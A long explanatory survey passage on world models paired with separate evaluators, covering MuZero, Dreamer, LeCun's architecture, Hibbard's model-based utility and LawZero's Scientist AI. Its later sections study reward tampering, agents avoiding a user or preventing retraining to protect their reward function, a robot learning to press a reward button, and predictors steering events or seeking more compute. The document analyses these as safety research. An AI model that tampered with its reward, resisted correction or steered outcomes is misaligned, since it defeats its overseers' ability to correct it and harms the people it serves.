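The model was less accurate for other policies. For each sampled state, the researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. They also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the value of the better policies that the agent learned later. This matters for planning because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low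 value.

To see the effect on planning, the researchers replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value estimates at the ends of the tree with random rollouts in the model, so that the result depended mainly on the model. In Cart Pole this search worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

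With the prior restored, the search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain possible with the true dynamics. In Breakout, the search never beat the prior. In Cart Pole, the researchers found that the prior kept the simulations close to the agent's usual moves, where the model's errors were smaller. A complete MuZero agent can therefore play well even if its model is wrong about most of what the agent could do.

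This is a serious problem for the claim that MuZero learns what planning needs. It learns roughly what is needed to evaluate plans like those it already follows. He et al. speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies. However, their test was harsher than normal play, because a complete agent also has its value estimates. In their runs, agents using normal search did substantially better than the policy prior alone. They also tested only plain MuZero, without the training losses that other researchers have added.

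### Adding prediction to MuZero

Anand, Walker and colleagues at DeepMind tested such losses in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They used Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. Their agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. Scores range from 0, the minimum possible, to 1, the maximum, and are averaged over the games.

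| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no world model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model, no search | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also predicting images | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own latent states | 0.64 |

The researchers built the Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action directly, to resemble MuZero as closely as possible apart from the model and the search. The contrastive loss trains the network to classify whether one frame could follow from another. The latent-state loss requires g's output to match the encoding of what the agent observes later, a requirement that plain MuZero doesn't have.

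All three additions helped, and the contrastive version matched plain MuZero's final score with a third of the data. The additions made little difference with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more, so a researcher who tests agents on a single unchanging game could miss the effect. The scores are medians of only three to five training runs, but the gaps are large. On robot tasks with new reward functions, the additions did not clearly help.

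Anand and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's latent state, without letting the decoder affect that state. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoded picture showed the player's current position accurately, but not the position five steps ahead. A version of MuZero trained to reconstruct images still tracked the future position. The player's position is relevant to planning, so plain MuZero was losing useful information as well as background detail.

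They suggest that in complex games it may be hard to learn even the relevant dynamics from rewards alone. A reward is one number, and in many games most steps give no reward, while every frame contains thousands of numbers to learn from. Their table also supports part of the case against likelihood, since predicting pixels helped least and the two better methods don't reconstruct the screen. Voelcker and colleagues describe extra losses of this kind as common in MuZero-style agents by 2025.

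### When the loss penalises a correct forecast

Voelcker and colleagues found a different fault, which appears when the model is stochastic, meaning that it predicts several possible outcomes with probabilities. Farahmand's loss compares two averages. In practice, a program usually draws one outcome from the model, takes one from the recorded data, and squares the difference between their values. For the ferry, averaging over many such pairs gives these results:

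| Model | Loss from exact averages | Loss from single samples | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| East or west, 0.5 each | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Always the middle pier | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always the east pier | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The correct forecast scores worse than predicting a middle pier that doesn't exist, and no better than being wrongly certain of the east pier. Half the time, the model samples one pier when the recorded landing was at the other, and the loss counts the difference as an error. In general, the sampled loss adds the variance of the model's own predictions, which is 4 for the two-pier model and 0 for the others. Training therefore pushes a stochastic model toward too much certainty, even with plenty of data.

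The program can draw as many samples from its own model as it needs, so it can estimate this variance and subtract it. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is calibrated, which means a model that minimises it also minimises the original loss. In the table, the correction removes the penalty on the true forecast but doesn't favour it over the middle pier, because value-aware training scores forecasts only by their value.

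The correction doesn't fully repair MuZero's version of the loss, which also trains the value function. Even with a perfect model of the ferry, the loss would often pair a predicted east landing with a recorded west one. The value estimates for both piers would move toward 6, and the courier could no longer tell that the east pier is better. The researchers recommend training the model with the corrected loss and learning the values with an ordinary value-learning method.

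The original MuZero avoids both faults because its deterministic model always predicts a single outcome. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough to predict expected values correctly one step ahead, even in a random world. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

### Judging world models by decisions

The dispute has returned with the large video models that researchers now use to train and test robots. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has run into objective mismatch again. Researchers often measure how realistic a predicted video looks, then present the model as a basis for a robot's decisions.

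Among the roughly forty works closest to decision-making, the most common measures were similarity to recorded video and the robot's final success, and many works reported only those two. Final success depends on the planner, the reward model and the data as well as the world model. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies in the right order. Almost none measured how much worse a plan optimised inside the model performed in reality than the model predicted, which is the sign of model exploitation.

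Two recent benchmarks support the complaint. WorldArena ranks models on sixteen measures of video quality and on their usefulness for robots, and the two rankings differ. RoboWM-Bench converts generated videos into robot actions and shows that video quality doesn't reliably predict whether the actions succeed.

None of this requires training a model for decisions alone. Yu and colleagues say they aren't proposing a new training principle. One of the tests they want is to change the action and check whether the predicted scene changes correctly. Researchers can run that test on a model that predicts scenes, but they could run it on MuZero's model only through its predicted rewards and values, or by adding a decoder.

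### Predicting only the winner

*Predict the Reward, Not the World*, an October 2026 preprint by Lee, Yang and colleagues, takes the argument to its conclusion and drops the world model. The paper is about AI agents that do machine-learning engineering by writing many candidate programs, running them, and keeping the one with the best score. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to predict which of two programs would do better. Lee and colleagues instead train a "world reward model", which reads the task and the programs and gives each program's probability of winning, without predicting anything about the run.

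Their central theorem is that imagining two training runs can't improve on the best choice based on the task and the code alone. Suppose that, given the task and the code, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. Choosing A is then right 70% of the time. A system that first imagines both runs has only the same information, so it can't do better, however long it reasons. Only a real run, even a short one on part of the data, would add evidence.

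An imagined run can also lead to a worse choice. In one of their examples, program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. Each log records success along with ten progress marks unrelated to success, and each mark is positive with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A very small model uses one number per program for all eleven entries. Maximum likelihood sets that number to 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the model picks B every time. The same model fitted to success alone gets 0.8 and 0.3 and picks A. This example makes the same point as the ball and the hedge, and it has the same limit, since a model with two numbers per program would get both success and the marks right.

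The trained system, ForeCritic, learned from 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53–62% for general-purpose language models. All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in training, as did many of the programs. On the 501 pairs where both programs were new, it was right 71.5% of the time.

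Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic into three agents and ran each on ten tasks. The agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. Average scores changed by no more than 0.01 for two of them and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for the third. Each agent ran each task only once, so small differences in score mean little. A selector that was right only 56% of the time lowered the scores of all three.

The experiments don't settle whether predicting the run is a mistake, because ForeCritic had learned from thousands of real results on these tasks and the general-purpose models hadn't. A fair test would train a world model of the same size on the same runs and let it predict the training curves before choosing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare training methods at matched scale. Their theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns the best possible use of the information,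 and a real network may come closer to that by working through intermediate steps.

In this report, a world reward model is an evaluator that scores actions directly, much as Q-learning does. Such a model suits a single choice with a fixed measure of success and thousands of past results to learn from.

### What observations could have corrected

The courier's two models give the ferry the same value, but a record of landings distinguishes them, because the first landing at the east or west pier refutes the middle-pier model. A test of value alone would not detect the error, since that model's predicted value of 6 will match the average of many trips.

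Now suppose that the road from the west pier closes and a trip from there becomes worth nothing. The ferry is then worth 4 on average, and the bridge, at 5, is better. With the two-pier model, the courier can work this out from one report of the closure. The middle-pier model has no entry for the west pier to update, so its figure for the ferry stays at 6 until the courier has made enough bad trips to bring it down.

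MuZero has the same problem to a greater degree. Only one of its three training targets, the reward, comes entirely from the environment. The value target includes the search's estimate, and the policy target comes entirely from the search, which relies on the model being trained. In a game the agent can play millions of times, real rewards eventually correct most errors that matter, but the correction comes late when rewards are rare or failures are serious.

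Wei and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where engineers typically develop the program that forecasts traffic separately from the one that steers. A forecaster that passes its own tests may still fail in the complete car. Training the forecaster for good driving addresses that failure, but if it then outputs only values, the engineers can no longer compare its forecast of where a cyclist would go with where the cyclist went. After a bad decision, they would have only a number like the cup robot's 8.5, which combines the forecast and the scoring.

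A decoder like the one that Anand and colleagues trained recovers some of this. But if the cyclist is missing from the decoded picture, either the latent state lacks the cyclist or the decoder failed to extract that information. If MuZero is trained with a loss for predicting its own latent states, engineers can also partly check a prediction by comparing it with the encoding of what the camera later showed. This comparison gives only a distance between two lists of numbers, so engineers can't tell from it whether the error concerns the cyclist or the hedge.

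## A factual world model with a separate evaluator

The engineers could compare the car's forecast with the path the cyclist actually took if the program kept its forecasts and its scores in separate parts. In this design, the planner combines the two by giving each plan π the score

score(π) = Σ P(outcome | π) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. P comes from the world model, which learns from what happened, and U comes from the evaluator. A change to U leaves P as it was.

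One argument for this design is that the world model can learn from large stores of recordings that contain no rewards. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022), a computer scientist then at Meta, estimated that pure reinforcement learning gives a learner a few bits of information for some of its samples, while predicting video gives millions of bits per sample. Another argument is that an agent built this way may be safer, because it may have no reason to tamper with its own reward. That depends on how a working design connects the world model and the evaluator, not just on keeping them separate.

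### Dreamer

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative of its kind. It has three neural networks: the world model, a critic that estimates values, and an actor, which is the policy. At each step t, the world model computes

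hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The memory h carries forward what the agent has observed and done. The encoder q takes the current image x and produces z, a short code for what the image shows. The predictor p predicts that code from h alone. Together, h and z make up the latent state. Small networks use this state to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

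Training on recorded experience reduces the errors in all these predictions. It could close the gap between the predictor's output and the encoder's code either by improving the prediction or by stripping the code of so much information that it becomes trivial to predict. DreamerV3 therefore gives improving the prediction ten times the weight of changing the code, and stops reducing the gap once it is below 1 nat.

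To learn behaviour, the program starts from the latent state of a recorded moment and makes a 16-step rollout. At each step, the actor picks an action, p supplies the new code in place of an image, and the reward predictor supplies the reward. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after the last step. Training then makes an action more probable if it led to a higher return than the critic had estimated, and less probable if the return was lower. Murphy calls this background planning, because the program looks ahead during training and not when the actor chooses actions in the real environment.

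The discount factor is 0.997, so the effective horizon is about 333 steps, far longer than the rollout. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the imagined steps would contain less than 5% of the total return and the critic would supply the rest. Most of the evaluation therefore comes from the critic, whose estimates depend on the world model's predictions and the actor's usual behavior as well as on preferences.

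The actor, the critic and the reward predictor all take the same latent state as input. Training them also changes how that state is computed if their gradients reach the part of the network that produces it. A gradient is a calculation of how each weight should change to reduce an error, and designers can block it at any point in a network.

| Source of the gradient | Does it shape the latent state? |
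|---|---|
| Error in the redrawn image | Yes |
| Error in the predicted code | Yes |
| Error in the predicted reward | Yes |
| Error in the critic's value | No in DreamerV2, yes in DreamerV3 |
| Training of the actor | No |

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains that DreamerV2 holds the world model fixed while the agent learns behaviour. DreamerV3 is less strict about this separation. Hafner and colleagues experimentally blocked "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping its latent state, which implies that both normally shape it.

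In the same experiment, the researchers took 14 tasks and blocked either the gradients from rewards and values or those from reconstructing the image. They found that Dreamer's performance relied mostly on the image gradients. MuZero, by contrast, learns without an image loss. DreamerV3 outscored it on a standard set of 57 Atari games, using a fraction of the computation. These are the developers' own results, and the two systems differ in many ways besides their losses, but the results show that a latent state trained mainly to reproduce observations can support very good decisions. With one set of settings, DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks.

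### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022) proposed a broader design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that he describes as "not a technical nor scholarly paper in the traditional sense". A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores these predicted states, and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

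The cost module outputs a single number, the energy, which measures the agent's discomfort, so the actor looks for plans with low energy. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) divide the module into an immutable intrinsic cost and a trainable critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Because the intrinsic cost is immutable, training can't corrupt it or correct mistakes in it.

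The actor can use gradients to plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module can estimate how an objective depends on its input and pass that information back to the modules before it. Suppose an agent's world model predicts a room temperature of 15 + 2a degrees when the heater is set to a. The cost is the squared distance from 21 degrees. At a = 1, the predicted temperature is 17 and the cost is 16. The gradient of the cost with respect to a is −16, so a higher setting would lower the cost. The actor raises a to 3, where the predicted temperature is 21 and the cost is 0.

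This gradient passes from the cost through the world model to the heater setting, and the model's weights have to stay fixed. If the gradient could change them too, it could bring the cost to 0 by raising the 15 in the formula to 19. The agent would then leave the heater at 1 and predict 21 degrees in a room that was still at 17. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes how the first Dreamer planned in a similar way, training its policy by sending value gradients back through the predicted dynamics.

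In LeCun's design, the world model, the cost module and the actor all use the state that the perception module estimates. Self-supervised learning trains the representations by predicting one part of the data from another. But the configurator prepares the perception module and the world model for each task, so the agent's goals can affect which details it represents.

### Utility computed from the model

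Alignment researchers reached the same division while working on a different problem. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent maximising a reward contained in its observations would use the box to give itself the highest reward, regardless of what was happening in the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

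The agent first looks for the program q₀ that best explains its history h of actions and observations. This is the program with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. It then averages the utility over the hidden histories z that the program considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matched the switch's actual position. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also turn on a delusion box, which shows it any position it likes, but then it loses track of the real one and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the agent instead scored matches with the displayed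 position, it would average 1 with the box on and would use it.

Hibbard shows this with examples but doesn't prove it for a general class of agents. The examples also depend on randomness in the world. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to watch, so it would lose nothing by using the box. The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists, which means describing what matters, such as a certain person's health, and relying on the agent to find it in the model later.

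Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) splits learning and acting between two agents. The first agent only builds a model and reports it. It learns how the world responds to actions by observing many separate programs of about human ability as they act and talk with people. Once the model covers each person's values, the second agent takes over and acts in the world.

This acting agent scores a possible future by letting a simulated version of each person explore it and rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard gives the simulated people the values that people hold when the agent starts, not the values they would hold in that future. Otherwise, the agent could raise its score by changing people until they were easy to please. The agent also counts only people who exist at the start, so it gains nothing by creating contented new ones.

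Hibbard doesn't prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He concedes that a simulated person would visualise the future rather than live through it, and that human values don't meet the conditions for a utility function. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he adds that the design isn't practically computable. He also wanted the agent to relearn people's values periodically, so its evaluator would change while it was running.

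### The tampering argument

If the evaluator can change, the agent might change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One floor tile sets the agent's reward for each rock to +1 or −1, another does the same for each diamond, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. They switch to the correct values if the agent visits the user.

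Suppose two rocks and one diamond are within reach. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will observe, so its best plan is to flip the diamond setting and then collect everything, for a reward of 3. Everitt and colleagues recommend current-RF (reward function) optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber. Such an agent scores every predicted future with the reward function it has now. With the present settings, collecting everything scores 2 − 1 = 1 and collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

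If θₜ stands for the settings at time t, the standard agent choosing at time k maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over later steps, and the current-RF agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ). The general argument has four premises:

1. The agent carries out the plan with the highest predicted score.
2. It computes all scores with its present reward function, including scores for times after that function would have changed.
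3. The function scores states of the world, such as diamonds in the goal area. It gives no points for the settings or for a high reward signal.
4. A change to the reward function doesn't affect the states being scored.

If all four hold, a plan that includes tampering scores no higher than the same plan without it, so the agent has no direct incentive to tamper, however capable it is. Everitt and colleagues prefer this to securing the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

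The fourth premise often fails, because a new reward function leads to new actions, and those change the world. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function, even from the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that plan for such changes from agents that plan as if their present function would control all their later actions. In the original grid, the best behaviour for each design is:

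| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-RF, plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the setting tiles | Rocks |
| Current-RF, ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or flip the settings | Diamonds |

Only the agent that ignores later changes does what the user wants, and it depends on the user to correct the settings. The agent that plans for changes would better protect its reward function from accidental damage, but here it protects the wrong reward function. Neither design helps with writing a good reward function.

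The premise can also fail in other ways. If other people can read the agent's reward function, the agent may gain from changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's response to a change would reveal something about the world, an agent that plans for later changes may tamper to learn it.

Everitt and colleagues also consider treating the user's preferences as a hidden fact that the agent has to learn. The agent then has no settings to change, and it has a reason to seek out the user. Its model describes what the user prefers, but nothing biases its forecasts toward those preferences. But the agent never observes the true preferences, so the designer has to specify how the user's instructions relate to them. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent could also go too far in seeking out the user, and Everitt and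 colleagues mention one that interrogates people by force.

An agent can corrupt the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's remedy and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs, which should still represent where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Retraining the world model could change how the model encodes them, so an agent that plans for later changes may have a reason to prevent retraining.

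### When the value function prizes the signal

Dreamer has a separate reward predictor but doesn't satisfy the argument's third premise, because the predictor learns from the reward signal the agent received. If the recordings include the agent raising that signal by tampering, the predictor will learn that tampering brings high reward, and the planner will then search for ways to tamper more.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays about AI designed like the human brain, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most of the cortex learns a world model by prediction, and that a learned value function scores thoughts and plans made of that model's concepts. He attributes the reward to a separate system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is largely innate and can't interpret those concepts. This system only sends a signal that corrects the value function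 after the fact.

What the agent ends up valuing therefore depends on which concepts get the credit when a reward arrives. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, and its value function is

V = w₁ × (parcel delivered) + w₂ × (reward signal high)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In normal work, both are true at once. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and ordinary gradient training from 0 sets both to 0.5. A plan to press a hidden button that turns the signal on without a delivery then scores 0.5, which beats doing nothing. If the robot presses the button, it receives 1 where it expected 0.5, and the correction goes to w₂. The only weights that fit both experiences are 0 for the parcel and 1 for the signal.

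This is a serious objection to any agent that learns its values from a reward signal, but such an agent won't always tamper with the signal. If w₂ is 0 when the robot first learns about the button, it has no reason to press it and may never get the experience that would change w₂. Many people refuse an addictive drug for a similar reason, even though they know it would feel good. Whether a robot learns to tamper depends on what it explores before its values settle and whether someone keeps the button out of reach until then.

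### Planning inside the world model

A world model may also do some planning itself, even when the diagram shows a separate planner. To predict a strong chess player, for example, it has to work out which moves are good. This is harmless as long as the result is only a forecast of the player's move. But training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own and chooses its predictions for their effects, and replacing the evaluator would not remove that goal. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside and analyze only whether the reward specifies the right objective.

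Hibbard proves that his model-building agent takes no unintended actions, because its report can't alter the history it has to explain. The proof assumes an exact search for the best program, so it doesn't cover a neural network trained by gradual adjustment. It also doesn't establish what the best program computes internally, and a program that accurately predicts people would have to represent their planning.

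How much this matters depends partly on where the data comes from. In a fixed set of recordings, forecasts can't influence the events they are scored on, because those events have already happened. Dreamer keeps adding recordings of its own behaviour, so its earlier forecasts help shape the events that later forecasts are scored on. No gradient runs through that loop, so training doesn't directly favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

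### A reward model learned from imagined driving

DROPJ keeps the two kinds of learning further apart than Dreamer does. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues designed it for cases where nobody has a suitable reward function and practising in the real world would be dangerous (*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, 2026). For example, a car that learns by trial and error has to hit a post to learn to avoid it.

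The researchers first train a world model on recordings of driving that contain no rewards. A person then drives inside this learned simulator for a few minutes and can crash without harm. The program cuts these drives into short segments and shows them to the person in pairs. The person says which segment is better and whether safety is the reason, for instance because the car in the other segment drives onto the grass.

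A reward model r̂ learns from these answers. It gives each segment a total reward, R₀ or R₁, and predicts that the person will prefer the first segment with probability

exp(R₀) / ( exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) )

Training moves this probability toward a label. In one suggested setting, the label is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. A gap of ln 3, about 1.1, between the two totals fits a label of 0.75 best. With a label of 1, training keeps widening the gap, so the reward model learns to penalise unsafe driving more heavily than driving that is merely slow.

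While driving, the agent samples many sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each leads, and adds up the rewards that the reward model assigns. It carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and then plans again. The world model's training ends before anyone expresses a preference, so no reward gradient reaches it. The agent also scores every plan with a reward model that stays fixed during the drive, which satisfies the second premise of the tampering argument.

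Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on a simulated car race and a harder version with potholes and other cars. Letting a person generate the imagined drives took much less computing time than earlier methods, which repeatedly search for informative segments and retrain the reward model. Preferences led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Safety reasons could make the driving safer, but sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety.

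The study shows that designers can add an evaluator to a finished world model, at least in a racing game, but not that this works better than training the two together. The person judges imagined scenes, so if the world model draws a pothole badly or leaves it out, the person's answers can't teach the reward model to avoid it. World models for richer settings also need far more data. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of video and still needed refinement on robot data.

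### One critic with different predictors

Keeping the parts separate also lets researchers replace the world model without changing the evaluator and measure the difference. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise.

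The policy, the critic and the world model are three adapters, small sets of added weights, on the same language model with 4 billion parameters. The critic estimates the probability that the current policy will go on to succeed. At every step, the policy proposes four actions, the world model predicts the text that would follow each one, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result gets the highest value from the critic. The researchers kept the policy and the critic fixed and ran 274 games with each method of choosing:

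| How the agent chooses among the four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from the untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the true next observations | 70.4% |

Training the predictor added 4.7 points, and predicting one step ahead perfectly would have added another 4. The trained model was exactly right in 99.7% of cases where the next observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the action revealed new objects. However much it is trained, the model can learn what cabinets usually contain but not what is in a particular cabinet the agent hasn't opened.

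Gao and colleagues estimated the real chances of success for 195 pairs of actions, and the critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly. In the quarter of pairs where the critic's two values were furthest apart, it ranked 71% correctly. So even with true observations, some of the remaining failures probably come from the critic, and others from steps where none of the four proposals was good.

The trained world model also had data that agents often lack. Of the 48,000 steps it learned from, 44% were actions that the policy had not chosen and that the researchers tried in copies of the game. In their full method, WM-PPO, the world model learns only from actions the agent takes. The critic's comparisons of predicted results become an extra training signal for the policy. The method gives a comparison more weight if similar ones have matched real outcomes before. Compared with the same reinforcement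 learning method without a world model, WM-PPO raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, a harder game of science tasks.

The finished agent uses only the policy, so it takes less compute to run but no longer produces a forecast before it acts. If it opens the wrong cabinet, an engineer has to run the world model and the critic again to find out whether the prediction or the value was wrong, even though neither was used to make the decision.

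## A predictor that does not plan, with goals held outside it

Dreamer's world model learns from recordings of the agent's own behavior, so prediction and action stay connected even where separate parts handle them. A stricter design removes this connection by training a predictor only to be accurate on a fixed dataset and leaving goals, planning and action to other programs or to people.

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals, and means of affecting the world. They want a system with a great deal of intelligence, few means of action and no goals. Their ideal is something like the law of gravity, which predicts the same fall for an apple regardless of whom it will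 hit. Their paper is a short overview, and a longer mathematical paper followed in the summer. Neither reports an experiment.

### Facts and claims

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. A language model, by contrast, gives probabilities for which words come next.

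Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take the Bayesian posterior as the target for training. They start from a prior P₀ over causal models, which are programs describing how each fact about the world depends on others. The prior favours short programs. Given a dataset Dₙ of n observations, the posterior is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Each causal model gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data, and the answer to a question is the weighted average of all the models' answers. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The network's training loss is 0 only if its answer, Q, equals the exact average, Pₙ, for every question.

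Most text is an unreliable description of the world, because people write to persuade, sell or entertain. The designers therefore want a program to sort every record before training, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. For everything else, the dataset states that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time, which is true even if the claim is false.

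Suppose a hotel owner writes online that the local beach is clean. The dataset records only that the owner wrote this, and the Predictor has to explain why. The beach may be clean, or the owner may want to fill the rooms. If the owner would write the sentence 95% of the time when the beach is clean and 80% of the time when it is dirty, reading it raises the probability that the beach is clean from 0.5 to only 0.54. If an inspector would write the same sentence 90% of the time when the beach is clean and 10% of the time when it is dirty, reading it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

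A component called the Explainer proposes these unobserved explanations, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever somebody claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates. This trains the Predictor to assign probabilities to facts, even in subjects where nearly all the data are claims.

The same labelling is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting goals that people express. A language model trained on the owner's website learns to continue the sales pitch, and one trained on a novel in which a robot pleads not to be switched off learns to continue the plea. The Predictor learns only that a novelist wrote the plea, and has to explain why the novelist wrote it.

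Two parts of this are unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list what the sorting program must achieve but don't supply the program. They also assume that a question phrased as a fact will get an answer about the world and not about what people would say, and they treat this assumption as something to test. When a listener at the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) named the risk that the meaning of an unobserved statement drifts during training. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out.

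### A forecast that starts a bank run

A predictor that doesn't imitate anyone could still end up steering events, because a forecast can change the outcome. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Suppose a bank's customers trust a predictor. If the predictor publishes a probability of 0.3 or less for a run on the bank, they stay calm, and a run happens with probability 0.05. If it publishes anything higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and a run happens with probability 0.99. A forecast of either 0.05 or 0.99 would therefore be correct once published.

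Suppose the designers train the predictor to reduce the error of its published forecasts. The average squared error is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training would push the predictor toward publishing the alarming forecast, and the bank would fail although nobody had given the predictor a goal.

Consequence-invariant training removes this pressure. The loss, the network's updates and the choice among its saved versions may depend only on the prior and the fixed dataset. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes, picking the version that made the fewest errors after release, and training the network to reduce errors it expects to make later. Bengio warns that a predictor rewarded for low future error might bias its answers so that engineers give it more computing power. The next training run can still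 use a larger dataset that includes later events as ordinary records.

The Predictor must nevertheless be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. The designers treat a published forecast as an action imposed from outside, written do(…), and ask what would follow from each possible value. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both consistent. The surrounding program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer the lower risk of harm, the Scaffold publishes 0.05. If no forecast is consistent, as when any warning of a run leads the government to prevent it, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest to being consistent.

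Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as publishing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast nearest to 0.5, the rule works here. But if the consistent forecasts were 0.02 and 0.6, the rule would select 0.6, and publishing it would start the run. Someone has to choose between the two futures, and this design has the advantage of putting that choice in readable code. The Predictor also has to predict how customers would react to a forecast that nobody has ever published, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem.

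Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance mathematically as a symmetry. If futures with the same past and equal prior probability are swapped throughout, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line at random, and published forecasts shift the odds of each step. A predictor that steered the point to +5 would have to push it right from both −2 and +2. But if left and right are interchangeable, a push right from +2 must be matched by an equal push left from −2, so a predictor with this symmetry can't steer to +5. It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image. They require only the training process to have this symmetry, because a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors, and they concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

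### Checking another system's actions

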